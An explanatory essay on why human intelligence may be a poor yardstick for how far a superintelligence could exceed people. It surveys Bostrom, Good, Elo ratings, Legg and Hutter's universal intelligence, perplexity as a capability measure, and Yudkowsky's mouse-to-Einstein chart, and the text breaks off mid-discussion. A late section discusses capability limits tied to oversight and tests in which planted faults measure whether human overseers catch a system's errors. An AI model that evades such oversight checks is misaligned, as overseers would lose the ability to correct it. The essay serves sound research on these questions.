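# Why human intelligence may be a poor reference point for judging how far a superintelligence could outstrip people

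## Using people as the measure of machine intelligence

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) includes the remark in a timeline of early ideas on the subject in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. People usually describe such machines as being as clever as a person, twice as clever, or cleverer than Einstein, because human minds are the ones they know best. But these comparisons may not show how far a machine could go beyond the ablest people.

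Several writers on AI think human intelligence is of very little use in judging how far a superintelligence could outstrip people. They see human ability as one level among many possible ones, with no special status as a unit of measurement and not particularly close to any limit. Their argument mixes several different ideas, and the main task in assessing it is to separate them.

### Definitions that set a floor

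In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

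All of these definitions set a minimum level of intelligence but no maximum. A chess program doesn't meet them, however well it plays, because chess is a single domain. A machine that beats the leading expert in every field by the margin that separates a champion from a club player would meet them. So would a machine as far above people in intelligence as people are above beetles, which Bostrom thinks is the more accurate comparison.

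Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One, speed superintelligence, can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the workings of a brain, running at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain. In a passage from organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom*, he writes that such an emulation would read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis estimate is consistent with that speed, since four years divided by ten thousand is about three and a half hours.

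A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom imagines a planet with Earth's communications technology and a million times its population. If there is one Newton or Einstein for every ten billion people, that planet would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises the idea as the ability to carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. One of Bostrom's illustrations is that chimpanzees and dolphins lack complex structured language and do not acquire it even with intense training. A mind with another faculty that is as useful as language, but that people lack, would be superintelligent in this sense.

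The examples used to illustrate superintelligence shape what a reader expects of it. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* illustrates speed superintelligence with a machine that invents general relativity within an hour, collective superintelligence with a team of Einsteins, and quality superintelligence by comparing Einstein with a person with an intellectual disability. That last comparison stays inside the human range, the spread of ability from the least to the most able people at a task. Bostrom also compares people with each other, contrasting those who lack a particular faculty, such as the ability to recognise a simple tune, with those who have it, but he compares people with other species too. A reader who pictures two people will probably imagine a smaller gap than one who pictures a person and a chimpanzee.

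### Unit, milestone and ceiling

A reference point is a known case that people use to judge unknown ones. Human intelligence can serve as a unit, a milestone or a ceiling.

Calling a machine "twice as smart as a person" uses human intelligence as a unit, which requires a quantity that can double. Speed can double, but *Superintelligence 5* observes that it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by a factor, especially when there are different ways of improving it. Test scores do not obviously help. If a future AI were shown to have an IQ of 6,455, to use Bostrom's example, nobody would know what it could do. An IQ of 130 is informative because researchers have data on how people with that score do at school and at work, and no such data exist for a score in the thousands.

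The phrase "human-level" treats people as a milestone that machines reach and then pass. Bostrom draws two such milestones on his graph of machine capability over time, one for a representative adult and a higher one for the combined ability of all humanity. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, the notes from an earlier session of the same group, lists some of the questions the phrase leaves open: whether the machine must match people at any price or at the price of a human worker, at which tasks, and which people. Farm machinery arguably reached the human level long ago if the test is the share of workers whom machines have replaced. If a machine must instead be at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first one to pass will be far better than people at many of them, and may not look "human-level" at all.

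Using people as a ceiling means assuming that the best human performance is at or near the best any mind could achieve. For example, someone might conclude that because a machine has caught up with the best mathematicians, there is little room left to improve at mathematics.

An argument can rule out one of these uses without affecting the others. Chess programs outplay every human player, so the best human play was never a ceiling on how well chess could be played. Human play still serves as a milestone, because historians can give the date on which a computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match. The result neither supplies nor rules out a unit of chess ability, since "three times as good at chess" is no clearer than it was before the match.

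Now suppose instead that someone proves that intelligence has no unit. "Twice as smart" then means nothing, but the ceiling is untouched. Geologists rank minerals on the Mohs scale by which one scratches which. The numbers on that scale are ranks and nobody can multiply them, yet diamond still sits at the top. In the same way minds might have an order without a unit, and people might, for all that the proof shows, be at the top of it. (Whether minds have even an order is a further dispute. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that anyone can rank them all on one line except arbitrarily.)

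### The case in three premises

Different writers supply different parts of the case against the human reference point. Put together, it has these premises:

1. Human abilities cover a small part of what is possible.
2. The process that produced those abilities was slow and constrained.
3. A lesser mind cannot see how far a greater one exceeds it.

The premise about coverage can be read as a claim about breadth or about height. On the first reading, there are many tasks that people cannot do at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people cannot detect electrical fields in water, dodge softballs while hovering in place, or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and that they fail at almost everything they attempt in the deep sea or the Earth's crust. On the second reading, a mind could perform much better than people at the tasks they can do. Human working memory is very limited,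 and people read and calculate slowly.

A wide range of possible abilities does not establish how far a machine could surpass people in any one of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves expect AI systems to combine superhuman strengths with odd weaknesses, and they think this more likely than a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything. A reader could accept all their examples and still doubt that a machine could be much better at physics than the best human physicist.

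In the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that evolution adapted people to chase deer, spear them and then argue for a larger share of the meat. Einstein had to do physics with that kind of brain. Bostrom calls human beings "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because they filled that niche by getting there first, not by being the best fitted to it. If the human level is simply the point that evolution, a slow process, had reached when civilization began, it is weak evidence of where the limits of intelligence lie.

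The premise about lesser and greater minds shifts the subject from what exists to what people can know. Yudkowsky remarks that a chimpanzee could not tell the difference between Einstein and the village idiot. In the better-known version, an ant tries to foresee what people do. The premise concerns how far the greater mind exceeds the lesser, and it allows that the lesser mind may know it is the lesser. Someone who loses every game to a stranger knows that the stranger is the better player, but may be unable to tell from the games whether the stranger is a strong amateur or the world champion.

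### A modest claim and a strong one

These premises are used to argue for two claims. The modest claim is that the human level is not a natural stopping place for intelligence. The strong claim is that the gap between people and a superintelligence could be so large that people cannot usefully bound or describe it.

Bostrom makes the modest claim when he writes that there is "no reason to suppose Homo sapiens to have reached the apex" of what a biological system could attain. David Chalmers makes a version of it in *The Singularity* (2010), where he argues that the limits physics sets on processing probably lie well beyond the human brain. The claim depends on the premise about coverage, in the sense of height, and the premise about evolution. Together they would mean that better thinking is possible and that evolution had no particular tendency to reach it. The claim does not depend on the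 premise about lesser minds, so someone who believed that psychologists could measure any superior mind exactly could still hold it. It is also compatible with a small gap, since machines might pass the best human experts and level off soon afterwards.

The strong claim has a long history. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* includes his forecast that an intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes a report of a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann about a point beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge adds that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge considers superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

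This conclusion requires the premise that a lesser mind cannot see how far a greater one exceeds it. It also requires a much stronger version of the premise about coverage, namely that there is a great deal of room above people, not just some. The premise about evolution helps less here because it gives a reason to expect room but doesn't indicate how much.

The strong claim also depends on an unlisted assumption, that people can bound a greater mind's abilities only by understanding it. An engineer who has never seen inside a particular heat engine still knows that it cannot exceed the thermodynamic limit on efficiency. If similar limits apply to minds, people could bound a superintelligence's abilities without understanding any of its thoughts.

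The strong claim implies the modest one, but not vice versa.

### What "how far" measures

The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* faults Bostrom's book for devoting little space to defining intelligence and for using three quite different conceptions of it. The question of how far a machine could outstrip people is similarly ambiguous, because it could refer to what goes into the thinking, how well the thinker does at tasks, or what happens in the world as a result.

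Distance in inputs is the easiest to quantify. Good guessed that the elements of computers would pulse about a million times faster than those of the brain, though he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably still need to do a great many things in parallel. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's figures for digital hardware: its components are ten million times faster than neurons and communicate with one another about two million times faster.

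We cannot infer differences in performance from these ratios. The same notes give the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster. Ten people searching side by side would find it only a little faster than one, unless they came up with a clever way to divide the work. It is not obvious how the time would change with the searcher's IQ. A tenfold increase in thinking helps by a different amount in each case, and those amounts would all change for another task.

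How much more a superintelligence could achieve than people depends on the world as well as on its intelligence. Bostrom (2009), in a short piece also titled *Superintelligence*, suggests that human brain power is arguably the chief factor limiting how fast civilization develops. If so, better minds should have large effects, but the history of science gives some reason for caution. A commenter in the discussion below *Superintelligence 5* informally counted the significant advances in four lists and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much, which would leave the total number of advances roughly level. Other participants disagreed about the explanation, with some blaming the way science is organised and others the exhaustion of the easy problems. If the count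 and the guess are even roughly right, a thousandfold increase in the number of scientists produced no matching increase in significant advances.

Good called society after the machine "unimaginable", which is a claim about the machine's effects. A technology's effects can be unimaginable even when its performance is fully known. A printer in the 1450s could count the pages a press produced in a day but could not have foreseen the Reformation.

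## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale

Someone who says a superintelligence would be "far above" people is treating intelligence rather like height, as something minds have more or less of, with distances between them. How much of this must be true depends on the comparison the speaker is making.

### Order, intervals and a zero

A scale must at least put things in order, and the Mohs scale of mineral hardness does only that, so each one-point step can represent a different increase in hardness. In laboratory tests, diamond (10) is several times as hard as corundum (9), while corundum is only about twice as hard as topaz (8).

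The sizes of temperature differences can also be compared on the Celsius scale, where a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. Ratios make sense on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero.

Claims about superintelligence rely on different kinds of scale. Calling a superintelligence "smarter than any person" requires only that minds can be ranked in order. Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence might stand to people as people stand to beetles requires a scale with measurable intervals, because it compares one gap with another. Calling a superintelligence "a thousand times smarter" requires a scale with a true zero.

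Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a graph of an intelligence explosion has time on one axis and intelligence on the other, so intelligence cannot be what is growing unless minds have a linear order. A claim of exponential growth needs more than an order, because anyone can renumber a scale that has only an order, as long as the order stays the same. Replacing every number with its logarithm, for example, turns an exponential curve into a straight line. Both numberings would be valid, so the same series of improvements could be described as either explosive or steady.

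The modest claim, that the human level is not a natural stopping place for intelligence, requires at most that minds can be ranked in order. The stronger claim, that a superintelligence could far outstrip people, is about the size of the gap between them. It therefore requires a scale that measures distances between minds, unless its defenders can describe the gap in another way, such as by listing things the greater mind can do that the lesser cannot.

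### The linear model and its critics

The linear model of intelligence is the assumption that all minds can be ranked on one line from least to most intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against it, building on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who doubts that AI will progress along a line from narrow programs through human-level systems to superintelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel begin with the point on the scale that represents human intelligence. They argue that it shifts because people revise it whenever machines reach it. Mastery of chess once seemed a pinnacle of intellect, but it stopped counting for much when computers achieved it. The point is also vague, since there is no agreed way to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses when comparing it with a person. Using humans as the standard is also arguably unprincipled, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask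 why apes aren't the standard instead, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at human skills such as spelling.

A committee could deal with some of this by publishing a fixed list of tasks and a fixed pass mark, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel's deeper objection, to using a single scale at all, would remain. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both, and there is no neutral way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. Someone could still choose a list and weights and report that a system has an intelligence of 3.56 according to Model X, but an equally plausible Model Y would give a very different number.

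Which of two systems ranks higher can depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose system A scores 90 at proving theorems and 30 at making sense of cluttered scenes, while system B scores 50 and 60. If the two tasks count equally, A wins by 60 to 55. If the visual task counts double, B wins by about 57 to 50. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also use vision as an example. Recognising objects in a messy room takes very complex processing, and it isn't clear that it should count toward the same quantity as solving verbal puzzles. But leaving it out would exclude a large part of what most human minds do.

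Psychologists already measure general intelligence with IQ tests, and people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. If abilities always rose and fell together, the weight given to each would hardly matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that the correlation holds, at best, only among humans. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests without having the other abilities that go with such a score in a person. This is a good reason not to apply IQ to machines, but it doesn't show whether the abilities of AI systems correlate with one another in some pattern of their own, which would have to be measured.

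Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made an earlier version of the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). His examples include the squirrel, which remembers where it has hidden thousands of acorns, and the pocket calculator. Each outdoes people at something but is very poor at most other things. Kelly also cited the engineering rule of thumb that no design can be the best in every respect at once, and he expected AI to produce many specialised kinds of mind. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions.

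### Beating another mind at almost everything

A mind that is better than another at every task ranks higher, even if there is no single correct way to weight the tasks. Decathlon scoring is similar. Somebody had to devise the points table that combines the ten events, and a different table would have changed the winner of some close contests. But an athlete who wins all ten events wins under any sensible table.

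Mathematicians call a ranking of this kind, which orders some pairs and leaves others unranked, a partial order. A squirrel and a person are unranked as long as the squirrel is better at finding its acorns. A machine that beat every person at every mental task would be smarter than people in a clear sense, even without a single scale. Bostrom's definition comes close to this, since it requires a superintelligence to exceed people in "virtually all" domains. A critic could still object by giving nearly all the weight to the few exceptions, but that would be an odd way to judge a mind.

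Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that such a machine is unlikely, and that the uneven systems they expect instead couldn't be ranked against people. The comparison would still be meaningful, because this reply is a forecast about what engineers will build. Evidence on the uneven results of current systems can help settle whether the forecast is right.

A partial order doesn't measure distance. A winning decathlete may have run the 100 metres half a second faster than the runner-up and thrown the javelin ten metres further, but these margins can't be combined into an overall margin without a points table. Likewise, a partial order can place a superintelligence above people, but "far above" has meaning only for one task at a time.

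### Elo ratings

In competitive games, results can provide intervals. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess federations use, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. If D is the stronger player's lead in rating points, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss. When D is 400, the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. When D is 800, it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Expressed as odds, a lead of 400 points is 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 is 100 to 1, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

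A lead of 400 points therefore means the same thing anywhere on the list. But the scale has no meaningful zero. A federation could add 1,000 points to every player's rating without changing any prediction, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400.

Elo ratings can measure gaps in skill that would be very hard to measure by direct play. A player who leads by 1,600 points should drop about one point in 10,000 games, and few people would play enough games to check. Raters can instead use a chain of intermediate players, each somewhat stronger than the last, which is how they can rate chess programs that no person can beat. This method matters for the premise that a lesser mind cannot see how far a greater one exceeds it. A player who always loses to a stranger could still find out how good the stranger is by watching the stranger play other people, without understanding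 the stranger's moves.

The chain works only if a single number can describe skill at the game. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of ratings can predict all the results.

Rating points also depend as much on the contest as on the players. A player who wins 60% of games against a certain opponent, with no draws, has a lead of about 70 points. If the organisers rated best-of-nine matches instead of single games, the same player would win about 73% of the matches and lead by about 176 points, because a longer contest gives a small advantage more chances to show. Noughts and crosses has the opposite effect, because two competent adults always draw, and even the cleverest mind imaginable would draw with them. A 400-point lead at chess and a 400-point lead at Go represent the same odds of winning, but not necessarily the same difference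 in intelligence.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define a measure of intelligence for any mind at any task. They started from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, and the total reward available in any one environment is at most 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. They believe that almost any game, problem or test fits this form.

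The score of an agent π, its universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ whose rules a computer could calculate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

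Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. A more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers but gives 58. On an IQ test the correct answer is 10, and Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should make the same choice, so their weights favour agents that do.

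On this measure Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher, because it does slightly better than chance in a vast number of simple environments.

The measure runs from zero, for an agent that earns no reward in any environment, to a maximum reached by AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more credence to the simpler ones, updates on what it observes and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute K. But its score is finite, which matters for the strong claim because it limits how far any mind could surpass people. Nobody knows what fraction of AIXI's score people would earn.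 If it were half, no mind could be more than twice as intelligent as people by this measure, but if it were a billionth, a mind could be up to a billion times as intelligent.

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to fix a reference machine, an idealised computer on which the programs run. They argue that the choice makes little difference, because any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes the lengths by at most the length of the translator. But the formula uses those lengths as exponents, so a translator of 100 bits could change the weight of an environment by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

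Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. For any computable policy, such as always pressing the same button, some reference machine gives enormous weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure. Under such a machine, the button-presser can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, while AIXI, designed for a different machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter had helped propose, is "entirely subjective".

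The same problem does much less harm in pure prediction. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of errors when the task is to predict a sequence. A predictor sees the right answer every time and can correct itself, whereas an agent that has to act may never try the action that would show it was wrong. One could allow only "natural" reference machines, such as those that are easy to simulate on some agreed machine, but choosing the agreed machine raises the same question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, and without that appeal the weights would lose their justification.

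This is a mathematical version of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint, with the choice of reference machine in place of the choice of weights. The theorem relies on contrived machines, and perhaps all the ordinary ones would rank a person above a mouse and a mouse above a chess program. But anyone using that as a defence would have to say which machines are ordinary and then estimate scores that nobody can compute exactly.

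A partial order can rank one mind above another only over a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter show that, across all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. So no superintelligence could beat a person, or even a beetle, in every environment. The words "of interest" in Bostrom's definition limit the list. Agreeing on a list is still much easier than agreeing on weights. Most people would accept that physics, medicine and military strategy belong on it, even if they could never agree how much each should count.

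### Perplexity

Elo ratings apply to one game at a time, and nobody can calculate universal intelligence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed a measure that AI companies already calculate. Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Pachocki argues that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. The essay treats predicting text and compressing it as equivalent, since the better a program can guess what comes next, the less it has to store.

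Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", then does the same for every token in the test text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It equals the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser just as uncertain.

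OpenAI's test text is internal computer code that it has kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives several of the values since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The last two columns of this table convert each loss with Raschka's formula, where "typical" means the geometric mean.

| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
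|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

The decline was uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and that large improvements resumed with GPT-5.3. The data are also in doubt, because OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out code, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

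Loss meets the requirements of a scale for measuring prediction. A drop of 0.1 saves the same amount of storage per token wherever it happens, and a loss of zero would mean that the model was certain of every token and always right. But it is very hard to say how such a drop translates into ability. The move from 0.99 to 0.76 raised the typical probability of the right token by only about ten percentage points, yet over the same stretch models went from writing passable essays to settling open questions in mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which values of the loss. If people were told that a future model will reach 0.6, they would know about as little about what it could do as they would about Bostrom's AI with an IQ of 6,455.

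A loss of zero is also impossible, because text is partly random. A file of code might contain a password or a date that no mind could predict from the preceding text, and programmers choose between equally good names for a variable. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss. For OpenAI's test code, the published values are consistent with a minimum as high as 0.70 or as low as 0.30. The models at 0.76 would already have covered about four fifths of the distance from GPT-3.5 to the best performance any mind could reach if the minimum were 0.70, but only about a third if it were 0.30.

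### Where people come on the perplexity scale

To use perplexity to measure how far a model is from people, we need to know how well people predict text. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that tried to measure this, using passages from a collection of web pages.

In one experiment, 60 people read passages on a website and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, were still right only 26% to 32% of the time.

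Perplexity requires a probability for each of about 50,000 possible tokens, so it can't be calculated from a person's single best guess. In the other experiment, 54 people therefore saw a passage with two candidate tokens, the real one and one that GPT-2-small had generated, and chose from eleven percentages to state how likely each was. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated human perplexity from 1,640 of these comparisons. It was worse than that of GPT-2-small, a small model from 2019 that often could not keep a paragraph coherent.

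The experiments may understate human ability. Some participants found the scoring system confusing, and the researchers believe the human perplexity was high partly because people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities. When they restricted the guessing game to tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. But an earlier study that Shlegeris and colleagues cite, which used 50 people and a podcast transcript, gave a similar result, with 28% accuracy for the people and 36% for GPT-2.

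The ranking of people below GPT-2-small at predicting text may well be right and still tell us little about intelligence. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to assign probabilities to all the plausible ones, which takes a great deal of knowledge about things like the frequency of rare names. People write much better than GPT-2 even though they predict worse. The forum essay *measuring artificial intelligence on human benchmarks* makes the stronger claim that GPT-4, measured objectively, is arguably "way past human intelligence already", but it concedes that it has no principled way to measure generality. A measure of intelligence that placed people below GPT-2-small would have got wrong the one comparison that nearly everyone agreed on in 2019.

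### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied to Pachocki in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss does not account for the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good results on tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

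Perplexity does not correctly rank finished AI systems, but at best only the raw models from which developers make them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but according to The Rupture Brief, Anthropic's internal capability index puts GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5. That difference arose after pretraining. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing similar loss for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, though the later model in each pair is much more capable.

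In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast ability rises among models with the same perplexity, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured ability by a model's score on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models of any perplexity improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (somewhere between 35% and 75%) would have happened even if models had not become better at prediction. Perplexity was still informative, since a formula using only perplexity and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov cautions that the estimate may not hold for the leading companies' private models.

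Ivanov also gives an extreme example where perplexity doesn't reflect capability. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to something that does occur, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

### Limits relative to people

As Kaplan summarises Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. Eight days after that essay, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". These limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing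 each one. The essay refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

A limit set relative to people needs a scale that includes them and a way to measure how far above them a machine is. Perplexity provides neither. If people predict text worse than GPT-2-small, machines passed them on this measure by 2019, and the remaining distance to the best possible score is unknown. Companies also can't yet compare their scores with each other because each tests its models on its own private code, as Kaplan notes. An index built from benchmarks would at least give GPT-4o and o1 different scores. But someone has to choose and weight the tests, so the index is another Model X, and a rival Model Y could put the same machine at a different distance from people.

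Companies could agree to stop at a fixed value of the loss. This would be a real limit that they could check, but it would no longer be defined relative to human intelligence. They could also set limits for individual tasks, such as how far a system may exceed the best human experts at breaking into computer networks. This would avoid the need for an overall scale, but it would require a long list of tasks, and people would argue about which ones to include.

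Pachocki's milestone compares AI with people differently, by how well people can oversee it. Testers can plant faults in a system's work and count how many the human overseers catch with whatever tools they have. The count gives some evidence of whether people remain in control, and testers can get it without knowing how intelligent the system is.

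## What the distances between apes, ordinary people and geniuses show

Even without an agreed scale of intelligence, people can consider how much more a person can do than a chimpanzee, or Einstein than an ordinary person, and then guess how much more a machine could do than Einstein. The best-known comparison of this kind is a chart that Yudkowsky used in lectures and described in a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences.

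### The line from mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky first draws intelligence as it appears in everyday life, as a line with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. On the chart he prefers, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, with the last two next to each other, and the line continues to the right of them. Another drawing shows how some academics seem to picture intelligence, with the mouse, the chimpanzee and several grades of people at even intervals and Einstein furthest to the right, ahead even of a "transhuman".

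Yudkowsky points out that the village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some minor genetic advantages, which Yudkowsky compares to engine tweaks, but a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both of theirs. He concludes that the step from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny in the space of possible brain designs, and that it looks large only because people socialise just with other people. Further along the same scale, he imagines a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet. He admits that such examples come from science fiction and that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

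At the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". The chart has no units, so it is hard to say who was correct. Yudkowsky was thinking of differences in design, while Hofstadter may have been thinking of what Einstein achieved.

Readers have drawn two further conclusions from the chart, but neither follows from anatomy. The first is that AI will cross the human range very quickly. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander (2017) gives the example of an AI that reaches the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. The second is that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's. Yudkowsky drew the line extending to the right of Einstein, but he needs a separate argument to show that it should.

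### How much people differ

The human range looks much wider if one judges people by what they can do. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by the AI research group AI Impacts, collects some of the evidence. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These gaps appeared among people who were already good enough to work in the laboratory or enter the contest. AI Impacts concludes that the human range is large compared with the space below it, but leaves open how much space there is above it.

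Large differences in output can come from much smaller differences in each underlying ability. Shockley's explanation was that publishing research takes several separate abilities whose effects multiply. A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight things would publish roughly 25 times as much (1.5⁸). The psychologist David Wechsler surveyed simpler human capacities in 1935 and found that the best person in a thousand typically exceeded the worst by a factor of only two or three.

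Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, objects to inferring similar performance from similar brains. She imagines a yard of almost identical-looking rocket cars, some of which can go a few hundred miles an hour while others barely move, perhaps because of a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could make a broken one fast in an afternoon, because nearly all the design work is already done. But someone building a first car from scratch would be wrong to expect it to reach rocket speed soon after it reached two miles an hour. Likewise, a genius may be a better-working copy of the design that everyone shares. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead person long ago without quickly reaching the level of a living one.

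She also attributes how widely people differ to a balance between the harmful mutations that arise in every generation and the natural selection that removes some of them. That balance would produce geniuses and dunces whether it was easy or hard to design a better brain. This undermines both the forecast that AI will cross the human range almost instantly and the argument that AI must cross it slowly because human performance varies so widely. AI Impacts accepts that the range alone supports no strong conclusion about the pace of progress.

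Alexander isn't satisfied with the mutation theory, because he still finds it hard to believe that the gap between a mouse and an average person isn't immensely greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein. He tries several other explanations:

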